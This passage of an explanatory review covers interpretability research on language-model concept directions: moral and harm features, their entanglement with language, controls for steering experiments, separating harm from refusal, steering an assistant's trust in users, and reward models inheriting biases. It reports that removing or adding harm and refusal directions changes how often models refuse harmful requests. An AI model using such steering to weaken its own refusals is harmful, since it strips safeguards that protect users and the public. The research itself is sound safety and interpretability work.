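Yu and colleagues then tested whether the features affect the models' answers. They added either the whole foundation direction or the combined direction of its top ten features to a model's activations and asked it to fill in a standard moral questionnaire. They scaled both additions to the same length, up to 20% of the length of the model's normal activations. With the whole direction, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In the four models with SAEs, the ten features had a larger effect than the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases.

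This is good evidence that something in the ten features influences the answers, but not that each feature does or that their labels describe what matters. No feature in the tables has a loyalty label, even though the features closest to the loyalty direction were among those tested. Yu and colleagues suggest that 50,000 documents were too few to find good examples of loyalty. If so, features can control a concept without labels that reveal it. The healthy food label could also suggest a concept that its feature doesn't control.

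Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is to add ten features that rank just below the top ten, or only those with labels that don't look moral. The other is to report all five scores every time. Yu and colleagues report only the matching score, but a direction that makes the model rate everything higher would raise all five, including the one for care.

They partly answer the second worry. They built a direction that runs from authority to care and applied it while the models answered a questionnaire about Schwartz's basic values. This should raise benevolence and universalism and lower tradition and conformity, a pattern that a general tendency towards high ratings could not produce. Scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, although these include summary scores that partly repeat the others. Answers to a question about political ideology moved as predicted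 in only 4 of 14 models. The experiment used whole directions, so it doesn't test whether the ten features work through a general tendency.

The larger effect of the features may also come with a loss of accuracy. In the Llama assistant, the strongest additions of the ten features lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the whole direction. In the other three models the loss was 1.3 points or less.

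### Harm features and the language of the prompt

The language of a request shouldn't affect whether it is harmful, so a language component in a concept of harm would clearly be contamination. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for one in the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They translated a set of ethically doubtful questions about technology from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. For each language and layer, they picked the five SAE features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language. Their harm features therefore relate to the model's upcoming answer rather than to how dangerous the question is.

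Entanglement was measured by finding each harm feature's highest cosine with any of the five language features and averaging the results. In the late layers, where the harm features were also most informative, the average over languages was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, with Hindi in Qwen reaching 0.57. In Gemma, the late-layer values were only about 0.08 to 0.13. The harm and language lists rarely had features in common, so comparing the lists alone would have missed most of the overlap.

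Gemma's low values may come from its SAEs rather than from the model itself. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained the SAEs for Llama and Qwen themselves, with one recipe, but used Google's published SAEs for Gemma. Training an SAE for Gemma with the same recipe would settle this. Measuring how much the harm features overlap with features for something irrelevant, such as the topic of the question, would also help, because late-layer features could be more similar to each other in general.

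The overlap has practical consequences. When developers adjust harm features to make a model safer, they may change its language as a side effect. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested this in several experiments that reduced harmful answers, two of which covered all three models:

| Model | Hindi: harm–language cosine | Hindi: fully fluent answers afterwards | Vietnamese–Chinese: cosine of harm features | Vietnamese–Chinese: drop in lines written in Vietnamese |
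|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 76% | 0.03 | 0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 79% | 0.81 | 61 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.04 | 95% | 0.22 | 5 points |

In the Hindi experiment, Llama and Qwen also often stopped answering in Hindi, while Gemma continued to. In the other experiment, the researchers swapped harm features found using Vietnamese prompts for features found using Chinese prompts, and Qwen mostly stopped writing Vietnamese. A German experiment on Llama used a layer with little entanglement (a cosine of 0.09). Harmful answers fell by 12 points, and the share of lines in German fell by only about 6.

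Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the cosine predicts the side effects and that developers could compute it before changing anything. The large contrasts fit this, but there are few experiments, and they differ in model, layer and language at the same time. Small differences don't follow the prediction. In Hindi, Qwen had a slightly higher cosine than Llama but slightly more fluent answers. The Vietnamese result also needs a different explanation from the one the table suggests, because exchanging the Vietnamese and Chinese harm features should change little if they were nearly the same. Qwen's Chinese harm features also overlapped with its features for the Chinese language (a cosine of 0.47), which probably matters more because the exchange then inserted some Chinese too. The experiment also removed features that predicted harmless answers to Vietnamese prompts. These overlapped with features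 for Vietnamese (0.45), so some Vietnamese was probably lost with them. In a follow-up with safety features perpendicular to the language features, the answers stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by only 12%, compared with 20%.

These experiments show that changing the harm features changes the language. Contamination is the reverse effect, where changing the language changes how the model judges harm. Overlap between language and harm directions makes this likely, because adding a language direction also raises the score on any harm direction it overlaps with. To demonstrate contamination, researchers would have to change only the language features and measure how the model judges the same question.

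### Semicolons and self-description

Some lists of features are weaker evidence of contamination than they seem, because of what the features were correlated with. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) publishes such lists for a method that selects features to improve a model's performance. For safety, it uses HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that also appeared in the probe studies. In Gemma-2 2B, the best feature at layer 1 has a label about semicolons and a correlation of 0.69. Several later ones are about self-identity, with correlations of up to about 0.75, and one at layer 22 is about food.

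Cho and colleagues recorded how active each feature became while Gemma wrote its answer, and correlated that with whether the answer was a refusal. Every request in HarmBench is harmful, so no feature could correlate with harm in this experiment. The correlations are therefore evidence of how Gemma's refusals are written, and show very little about its concept of harm. Refusals tend to be in the first person ("I cannot fulfill this request"), which is enough to explain the features for self-description. The semicolon feature may respond to some other regularity in how Gemma words its refusals. The correlations are too high to be luck, even though the method picked the best of about 16,000 features on only 108 prompts.

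Cho and colleagues' results from amplifying the features fit this reading. In one run, the model refused 60% of harmful requests, up from 46%, but it also refused 22% of safe requests that contained alarming words, up from 2%. Amplifying features that represented harm should have had little effect on the safe requests.

Cho and colleagues also listed the features in Gemma that correlated best with right answers on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the information given, and a biased model answers them with a stereotype. Many of the listed features have labels about program code and formatting. In a separate analysis, Cho and colleagues took features selected for a general knowledge test, removed all those concerned with formatting, and amplified the rest. Accuracy on the unanswerable BBQ questions was 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for the features selected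 on BBQ itself and 59.5% with no features amplified. Formatting features therefore aren't necessary for the improvement. But the remaining features had labels about medicine, research, mathematics and chemistry, which have no obvious connection with stereotypes either. Either the labels don't describe what the features do, or the features help with multiple-choice tests in general.

### Cleaning a concept direction

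If an SAE can identify foreign components, it should also be possible to remove them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, propose an automatic method. They score every feature by how well it distinguishes the positive texts from the negative ones:

$$s_i = \frac{\lvert \bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-} \rvert}{\sigma_{i,+}^2 + \sigma_{i,-}^2}$$

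The numerator is the difference in average strength between the two groups, and the denominator is the sum of their variances. The method then multiplies the strengths of the best features by a factor between 10 and 100, rebuilds all the activations, and extracts the concept direction again from the result.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on six concepts, including sycophancy, corrigibility and political speech, but not harm, fairness, consent or trust. For every concept, the cleaned directions changed Llama-3.1-8B's output in the intended way more often than the uncleaned ones. With the difference of means, the success rate rose from 20% to 36% for political speech, but only from 28% to 30% for corrigibility. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so the gain for corrigibility is one prompt. They also tried up to 35 combinations of settings per concept. If they chose the best combination on the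 same prompts, part of the improvement is due to that selection.

The method has a more basic difficulty with contamination, because it amplifies whatever separates the two groups. In the earlier worked example, harm added 1 along one axis and commands added 3 along another, with a random variance of 0.25 on each. Suppose the SAE has one feature for each axis. When 90% of the harmful texts and 40% of the harmless ones are commands, the harm feature scores 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the command feature scores 1.5 / 3.47 = 0.43, so the method correctly ranks harm higher. But if all the harmful texts and none of the harmless ones are commands, the command feature scores 3 / 0.5 = 6. Multiplying that feature's strength by ten changes the difference of means from (1, 3) to (1, 30) and raises the share of phrasing from 90% to 99.9%. The method can therefore reduce noise that varies from text to text, but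 it worsens a consistent bias in the examples.

A person could instead read the labels and delete the features that don't belong. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing seemingly irrelevant features sometimes made a direction more effective. This method requires accurate labels and a stated standard for what belongs, and absorption may leave part of the deleted component behind in more specific features. A researcher who deletes a feature for commands from a harm direction should therefore score the bread recipes again. If they still score as more harmful than the same requests worded differently, the direction still partly reflects the grammar of commands.

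## Changing a concept to see what it does

Scoring the bread recipes again would show whether a cleaned harm direction still contains information about grammar, but not whether the model uses the direction. One layer can compute something that no later layer uses, and a probe will still find it because the information is there.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures how much the features that align with a probe can differ from those that affect the model's behaviour. It breaks a probe for true and false statements in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features, then ranks them by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked high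 only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

### Adding and removing a direction

In symbols, steering with a direction *v* changes an activation *h* to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength α works like a dose. Activations differ in length between layers and models, so researchers often state the dose relative to the usual length at that layer. Removal takes away whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length one,

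$$h' = h - (\hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v$$

In the two-number example from the first section, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation was (2, 1), which gave a score of 2.0. Steering with α = 3 moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the score to 5.0. Removing the direction instead moves the activation to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the score to 0.

Steering tests whether the model uses a direction *v*. Suppose that later layers respond only to the activation's score on some direction *r*. Adding α*v* to the activation changes that score by α*r*ᵀ*v*. If *v* is perpendicular to *r*, steering has no effect, however well *v* separates harmful from harmless texts. Real networks are not linear, but this is a reasonable approximation when α is small.

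The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models. The best directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and those for steering were consistently closer to the difference of means. This makes sense because a trained probe's direction is tilted to improve classification, and the model's own computation need not depend on that tilt.

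A probe's weights apply to the rescaled activations on which researchers trained it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that before removing the probe's direction from the original activations, researchers must divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. Otherwise they remove a different direction from the one the probe used.

### Doses and controls

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction changes what it writes, so a single comparison of steered and unsteered answers proves little. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) use several of the standard controls in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They study the assistant version of Gemma-2-9B, which words its refusals differently depending on the request. It tends to refuse harmful requests with a warning about danger, and questions about its hidden instructions with a remark about being a language model.

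One experiment took the difference between the model's mean activations on ten harmful requests and on ten factual questions, and added it at layer 20 while the model answered ten questions about itself. A strength of 1 adds the full difference between the two means. The reverse experiment used harmful requests and added a direction for questions about the model. The table gives the number of matching expressions per 100 tokens.

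| Strength | Danger expressions, after adding the harmful-request direction | "Language model" expressions, after adding the self-reference direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 | 2.75 |

The steady rise in the middle column is a dose-response curve, which is much harder to explain by chance than a single changed answer. Steering with random directions of the same length produced only 1.13 to 2.16 danger expressions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so the steering mainly changed how it refused.

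Fluency checks are necessary because an incoherent answer can contain almost any words. At layer 20, the answers stayed coherent at every strength and kept their usual length. At layer 31, a strength of 1.5 made every answer incoherent, so word counts there would be meaningless. Capability tests detect damage that leaves the text fluent. For example, the Llama assistant lost general knowledge when Yu and colleagues steered it with moral features.

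Random directions are a fairly weak control because, in a space of 3,584 dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. A stricter control would be a direction that separates two kinds of prompt, such as recipes and poems, which carries real content but is unrelated to harm.

Khindkar and Povarova also report that the harmful-request direction affects wording about ten times as strongly as the self-reference direction. But the counts they give rose by 7.8 and 2.5, a ratio of about three, and the two lists of expressions differ in length.

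Null results need controls too. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but steering the model slightly along the probe's direction never made it answer a rival truthfully in 1,000 trials. This puts the rate of truthful answers under that steering below 0.3% with 95% confidence. However, the rate was already zero without steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. Steering every trial in the same direction can also hide an effect if some trials need the opposite push.

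### Separating harm from refusal

Khindkar and Povarova's direction came from harmful requests, but it changed the wording of refusals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Jiachen Zhao and four colleagues (2025), suggests how such a mixture arises. A few fixed tokens follow each request to an assistant to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model may stop refusing a request if these tokens are missing, so they read the activations at both the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

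At both the last token of the request and the end of the prompt, the researchers formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal coincide in these clusters, so the researchers used the model's mistakes to separate them. These were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the mistakes lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's response.

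Wording could explain the first of these results, since harmful requests use similar vocabulary whether or not the model answers them. The steering experiments are better evidence. The harm direction was the difference between the cluster centres at the last token of the request. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, an angle of roughly 84°. But adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals isn't enough to distinguish them.

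*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then uses a task in which harm and refusal lead to opposite answers. The model reads a request, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, and is told to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that considers the request harmful therefore has to use a word that normally begins a helpful answer. The table shows the reported pattern.

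| Request | Without steering | After steering with the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The refusal direction apparently pushes the model towards negative words, whatever they mean in context. The answer in the bottom right corner is the clearest evidence. If the direction represented harm, adding it to a request for a bomb should have made "Certainly" even more likely. Instead the model answered "No", which here means that the request is harmless.

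This suggests that the refusal direction may be misnamed. A model that answers "No" to the question has still answered it, so the direction may represent words typical of refusals more than the decision to refuse. The conclusion about harm doesn't depend on what the refusal direction represents, because only the harm direction changed the answers the way a changed judgment would.

A contrast between refused and answered requests mixes the model's concept of harm with its tendency to refuse. Reading the last token of the whole prompt, as researchers commonly do, makes the mixing worse. Khindkar and Povarova read the same position, which may be why their direction contained so much refusal wording. Suppose an auditor finds that the name of a religious group raises the score on such a "harm" direction. The model may associate the group with danger, which would be a fault in its concept of harm.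 Or assistant training may have taught it to decline when the group comes up, which may leave that concept intact.

An auditor can reduce the confusion between harmfulness and refusal by reading the model's activations at the last token of the request, and by including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The auditor can then steer with the resulting direction on the reversed question to test whether steering changes the model's judgment or only its wording.

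### Steering an assistant's trust in its user

Trust allows a similar test. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, ask whether an assistant relies on claims by its user that it can't check. They built 2,000 conversations around the three grounds for trust in Mayer's account:

- **Ability.** The user claims expertise, reports having completed a step, or supplies information that may be incomplete.
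- **Benevolence.** The request affects somebody else, puts the user at risk, or produces something the user will send or run unchanged.
- **Integrity.** The user's story changes, the user overrules an objection, or an earlier statement has turned out to be wrong.

Each conversation has a trusting and a distrusting reply, and both help with the request so that distrust is kept separate from refusal. In one example, a user says a manufacturer's email gives a new tightening value for some engine bolts. The trusting reply tells the user to use the new value, while the distrusting one says to use it if the updated sheet confirms it. Claude Opus 5 wrote and screened the conversations, and in a sample of 60, human judgment agreed with the label of the trusting reply 88% of the time.

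The difference of means plays no part in this method. Training searches for one vector per layer that changes the probabilities of the replies, while the model itself stays fixed. The main term of the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_d(r_T)}{\pi_0(r_T)} - \log\frac{\pi_d(r_D)}{\pi_0(r_D)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here *r*_T and *r*_D are the trusting and distrusting replies, π₀ is a reply's probability without steering, and π_d is its probability with steering strength *d*, which is randomly +1 or −1. The constant β sets the scale, and σ is the logistic function. Minimizing this makes the trusting reply relatively more likely when the vectors are added and less likely when they are subtracted.

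Lasnier and colleagues trained on 1,800 conversations and tested on the other 200. They used six instruction-tuned models from three families: Qwen 3.5 (9 and 27 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). They steered each model at strengths from −2 to +2. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and chose the more trusting, judging every pair in both orders. If steering made no difference, the steered reply would win 50% of the time. In all six models, its win rate rose with strength, from low at negative strengths to high at positive ones. The judge agreed with human verdicts in 78% of 60 comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

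The researchers trained one set of vectors for the user's last message and another for the assistant's reply. Both sets shifted trust to a similar degree, but they had little in common:

| Model | Cosine between user-turn and reply vectors |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.135 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.038 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.019 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.059 |

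Even at the largest of these values, 0.165, less than 3% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the model represents trust differently in the two places, but perhaps only one of them involves trust in the user. Vectors that act on the reply can favour phrases such as "if the sheet confirms it", much as the refusal direction favours "No". Vectors that act on the user's message can affect the reply only through what the model computes before it starts to answer. This makes them better candidates for a concept of trust, although training could still have made them favour the same phrases indirectly.

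Other controls make it less likely that the trust vectors are really changing refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the three smaller models, the trust vectors' average cosine with the refusal and sycophancy directions stayed below 0.02. This is weak evidence on its own, since the two sets of trust vectors also have low cosines with each other and similar effects. But the researchers also steered with the refusal and sycophancy directions, and neither reproduced the effects of the trust vectors.

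Language accounts for at most part of each vector. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors trained on English, Chinese, Spanish and French versions of the conversations had cosines of 0.56 to 0.64 with each other. If the shared part is perpendicular to the rest, it makes up about 60% of each direction. The rest may come from the language, the translation or chance differences in training.

The average score on four capability tests stayed within 2.7 points of normal at moderate strengths. But at a strength of −2, Qwen3.5-9B's score on a hard reasoning test fell from 22.6% to 13.3%, so the results at ±1 are easier to interpret. In tests with agents, lowering trust generally reduced harmful actions and raising it generally increased them.

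The study doesn't show what the trust direction is made of. Each set of vectors comes from ability, benevolence and integrity together, so benevolence might contribute a great deal or almost nothing. Training a separate vector for each ground and comparing their effects on each kind of conversation would test how much each contributes. It could also help explain the negative cosine between trust and benevolence that Debnath and colleagues found in GPT-J.

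### When steering fails or works for the wrong reason

A positive average can hide many failures. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's attitudes, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. Each direction came from 250 pairs of answers, and the test used 500 other questions. The measure compares the model's raw scores (logits) for the answer that shows the behaviour, *y*⁺, and the answer that doesn't, *y*⁻:

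$$\Delta m = \left[\mathrm{logit}(y^{+}) - \mathrm{logit}(y^{-})\right]_{\text{steered}} - \left[\mathrm{logit}(y^{+}) - \mathrm{logit}(y^{-})\right]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The average Δ*m* across all the behaviours was positive, but Δ*m* was negative for about a third of the questions, so steering made the intended answer to those questions less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

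Two properties of the training examples predicted how well steering worked. One is how closely the difference within each pair agrees in direction with the average difference. The other is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the direction, which Braun measures as

$$d' = \frac{\lvert m^{+} - m^{-} \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2\right)}}$$

where *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance of each group's scores. When both properties are weak, a single direction is probably a poor description of the behaviour. More examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, because about 150 pairs were enough to fix most of the directions. The same behaviours also tended to be hard to steer whatever the prompt format.

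Averaging could easily mix different ideas of fairness. If half of a researcher's pairs concern equal shares and half concern earned shares, the average may fit neither. Steering with it would then fail on many questions even if the model had good concepts of both.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by what happens inside the model. In the most common kind, which accounts for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation has a negative score on the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. A simpler explanation for some cases is that the prompt starts further from the target and needs stronger steering. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the model is so sensitive to small disturbances that steering has no orderly effect.

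Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. The answer in Braun's tests was always a letter or a "Yes" or "No", and earlier work he cites found that models tend to produce particular answer tokens even when the training data are balanced. A direction that only promotes "Yes" would look like a direction for fairness on any question where "Yes" is the fair answer. Reversing the options exposes this, as reversing the question did for the refusal direction.

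### What a successful experiment establishes

If steering passes these controls, adding the direction at that layer and dose is enough to change the behaviour, but other directions may work too. Suppose again that later layers respond only to *r*, and let *r* be (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 2), even though 80% of the second vector's squared length comes from its component perpendicular to *r*. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding perpendicular components left the steering effect essentially unchanged for five traits in two models. It concludes that behaviour alone can't show that a vector represents a particular concept.

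Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the direction. Later layers might respond to a direction along which ordinary texts never differ. Steering along it would change the model's answers, but the direction would explain none of its usual judgments. This applies to steering with moral features and with emotion vectors. A direction can also be easy to read but unreliable for steering, as the earliest ones in *harmfulness directions in olmo* were.

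Removing a direction seems to test directly whether the model normally uses it, but a small loss of accuracy may mean only that the experiment removed too little. *Refit the Probe* compares the loss after removing a probe's direction with the loss after removing each of 200 control directions. Removing the probe's direction always caused the largest loss (*p* ≤ 0.005), but in the pretrained models, the information survived. Researchers should therefore train a new probe after the removal to see whether the concept is still readable.

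Removing features gives more convincing evidence when it changes one behaviour but not another. Khindkar and Povarova removed the 250 features most associated with harmful requests, and refusals of such requests fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100%. Removing the features for self-reference had nearly the reverse effect: the model still refused 95% of harmful requests but only 35% of questions about itself. Each figure comes from only 10 to 20 prompts, but general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

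### Removing one component and repeating the test

An audit needs to know which part of a concept direction produces its effect. To test grammar as a component of harm, one can split the harm direction *v* into a part along a grammar direction $\hat c$ and a remainder:

$$v = (\hat c^{\top} v)\,\hat c + v_{\perp}$$

One then steers the model separately with *v*, its grammar part and the remainder, all at the same α, and asks each time whether harmless requests could cause harm. The grammar direction has to come from texts balanced for harm. Otherwise, removing the grammar part from *v* will also remove some of the harm concept.

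Suppose *v* has a cosine of 0.6 with the grammar direction, so that grammar makes up 36% of its squared length, and steering with *v* raises the share of harmless requests the model calls harmful by 40 percentage points. If steering with the rest of *v* alone raises that share by 38 points and steering with the grammar part alone raises it by 2, grammar contributes very little to the effect. If the rest gives 15 points and the grammar part 25, most of the effect comes from grammar. If the two don't add up to roughly 40, the steering is probably too strong for the effects to be additive.

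The remainder should keep its reduced length of 0.8, because scaling it back to one would hide part of the loss. As a control, we can instead remove a direction chosen at random among those with the same cosine of 0.6 with *v*. The remainder would then keep about 64% of the effect, or 26 points. Only an effect clearly below 26 points after removing grammar would show that this does more than removing an arbitrary part of the same size.

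This experiment still concerns a direction that the researcher adds. To test what the model does by itself, one can leave *v* out and change only the grammar in an ordinary activation. Let *h* be the activation for "How to make a bread" and *h*ᵣ the activation for the same request in different words. Then

$$h' = h + (\hat c^{\top} h_r - \hat c^{\top} h)\,\hat c$$

gives the original request the grammar score of the reworded one and leaves the rest of its activation alone. The dose can't be unnaturally large, because it comes from a real request. If the model called the original harmful and now calls it harmless, it was using grammar in its judgment. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use grammar, or it may be reading the grammar from other directions, so a new probe for grammar should be the next step.

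## Tracing a component back to the training data

Even if an experiment shows that a model uses grammar when it judges harm, separate evidence is needed to show that it learned this from text. Two directions can overlap because the network had too few dimensions to keep them apart, like neighbouring concepts in the pentagon. An overlap can also come from the random numbers that training starts from, or from the way words are split into tokens. If it does come from text, the source could be the small collection used for assistant training rather than the vast one used for pretraining.

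A component is inherited from some text if it would be missing or weaker without that text. Researchers can test this directly by retraining the model on altered text, but retraining takes a lot of compute, so they also use evidence that takes less compute to gather.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Saved copies from one training run | When the component appears | Low, if the developer has published the copies | Which text produced it |
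| Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions | Two released models | Whether the component predates assistant training | Low | What in either stage produced it |
| Data attribution | A model, its training text, and a behaviour or direction | An influence score for each document | Moderate to high | Whether removing the document would really have that effect |
| Retraining | Two versions of the training text | Two models to compare | Low for a small fine-tune, very high for pretraining | Whether other models would respond the same way |

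### Checkpoints and base models

Comparisons of checkpoints have already shown when some components formed or changed. The moral directions in OLMo-2 1B overlapped within the first 1% of training, and the harm directions in OLMo 3 shifted most at the start of assistant training. If a component formed or changed in the middle of pretraining, the timing is little help in finding which data caused it, because developers usually shuffle the text, so every stretch contains much the same mixture.

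Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, small parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "B" next. They form during a limited period of training, but the samples that contributed most to them, by the researchers' estimate, were spread evenly through the training text. Knowing when the heads formed therefore tells us how much text the model needed, but not which text mattered.

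The boundary between pretraining and assistant training is more informative, because the text changes there. Yu and colleagues used it when they compared moral directions in base models and their assistant versions. But a base model may already have been trained on text that resembles assistant training data, so a component in it may not come from ordinary text. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, wanted a base model that was still poor at following instructions and had to reject Qwen2.5-7B, which already followed them well, probably because of an extra training stage before its release.

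### What reward models inherit

Reward models provide a more controlled comparison. A reward model scores an answer by how much people would like it, and developers train assistants to write answers that score highly. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the original model's values remains after this training.

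The method builds on earlier work by the same researchers, who gave a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. This ranks every possible one-token answer, so nobody has to choose which answers to test. A reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

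To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One lists words for agency, the pursuit of individual goals (success, ability), and for communion, relationships with others (love, family). The other lists words for the five moral foundations. They scored the words with ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, using 27 prompts that ask for the best thing and 27 that ask for the worst.

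Agency words ranked higher as answers to "the best thing" in the Llama-based models than in the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked lower. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, so the two families overlap a great deal. The difference is clearer in the ten highest-ranked answers to "the best thing", which included on average 5 communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based ones. Communion words ranked higher overall even in the Llama-based models.

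The results for moral foundations are less clear. For "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed for "the worst thing". The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the two families may favour different words as one-word answers, whatever the question. The difference for fairness was not significant on the negative prompts.

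Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models underneath, using the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion nouns. They found it in the instruction-tuned versions and also in the pretrained ones, so it predates assistant training. They also ranked the whole vocabulary by how far the two models differ. If *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's, the score is

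$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The weight in front gives low scores to tokens that both models are very unlikely to produce. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.44. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio but scores only about 0.000003. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked last except for a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

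These comparisons still involve models that differ in many ways, so the researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama with the same preference data and settings. Any systematic difference between the results must then come from the starting models. With about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset, the gap narrowed at first, but it stabilized about a third of the way through training and never closed. With subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank as the amount of data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. The source of the data made little difference.

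In an exploratory test with Alibaba's Qwen, which leans even more towards communion than Gemma, training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the other models. Two public reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings too.

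The experiment is strong evidence that reward models inherit something from the models they start from. It is less clear how hard that inheritance is to remove. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, so training all the weights might have removed more of it. The preference data were also general, and probably few pairs compared freedom with love. Training on pairs that don't bear on a difference doesn't teach the model to remove it, and a much smaller number of relevant pairs might have done so.

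The study also can't identify the text responsible, because Gemma and Llama differ in design and size as well as training data, and nobody altered the data of either. A word ranking measures a model's preferences among words, and a model that ranks fairness words highly may still have a bad concept of fairness.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Data attribution tries to find the individual documents behind a behaviour. Ideally, one would delete a document, retrain the model and see what changes, then repeat this for every other document. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training document *z* on a test text *z*′ as

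$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

*L* is the loss, the model's prediction error on a text. Its gradient, ∇*L*, has one number for each of the model's parameters, giving how fast the error changes with that parameter. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one also improves the model's predictions of the other. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error over the training text curves as the parameters change. Where it curves sharply, changing a parameter much would raise the error on the rest of the text, so one document can hardly move that parameter.

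For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a test text has gradient (1, 1). Document A has gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Without *H*, A has an influence of 2 and B has an influence of 1. If the curvature of the average error is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature reduces A's influence to 0.5 and leaves B's at 1, so B is now more influential than A.

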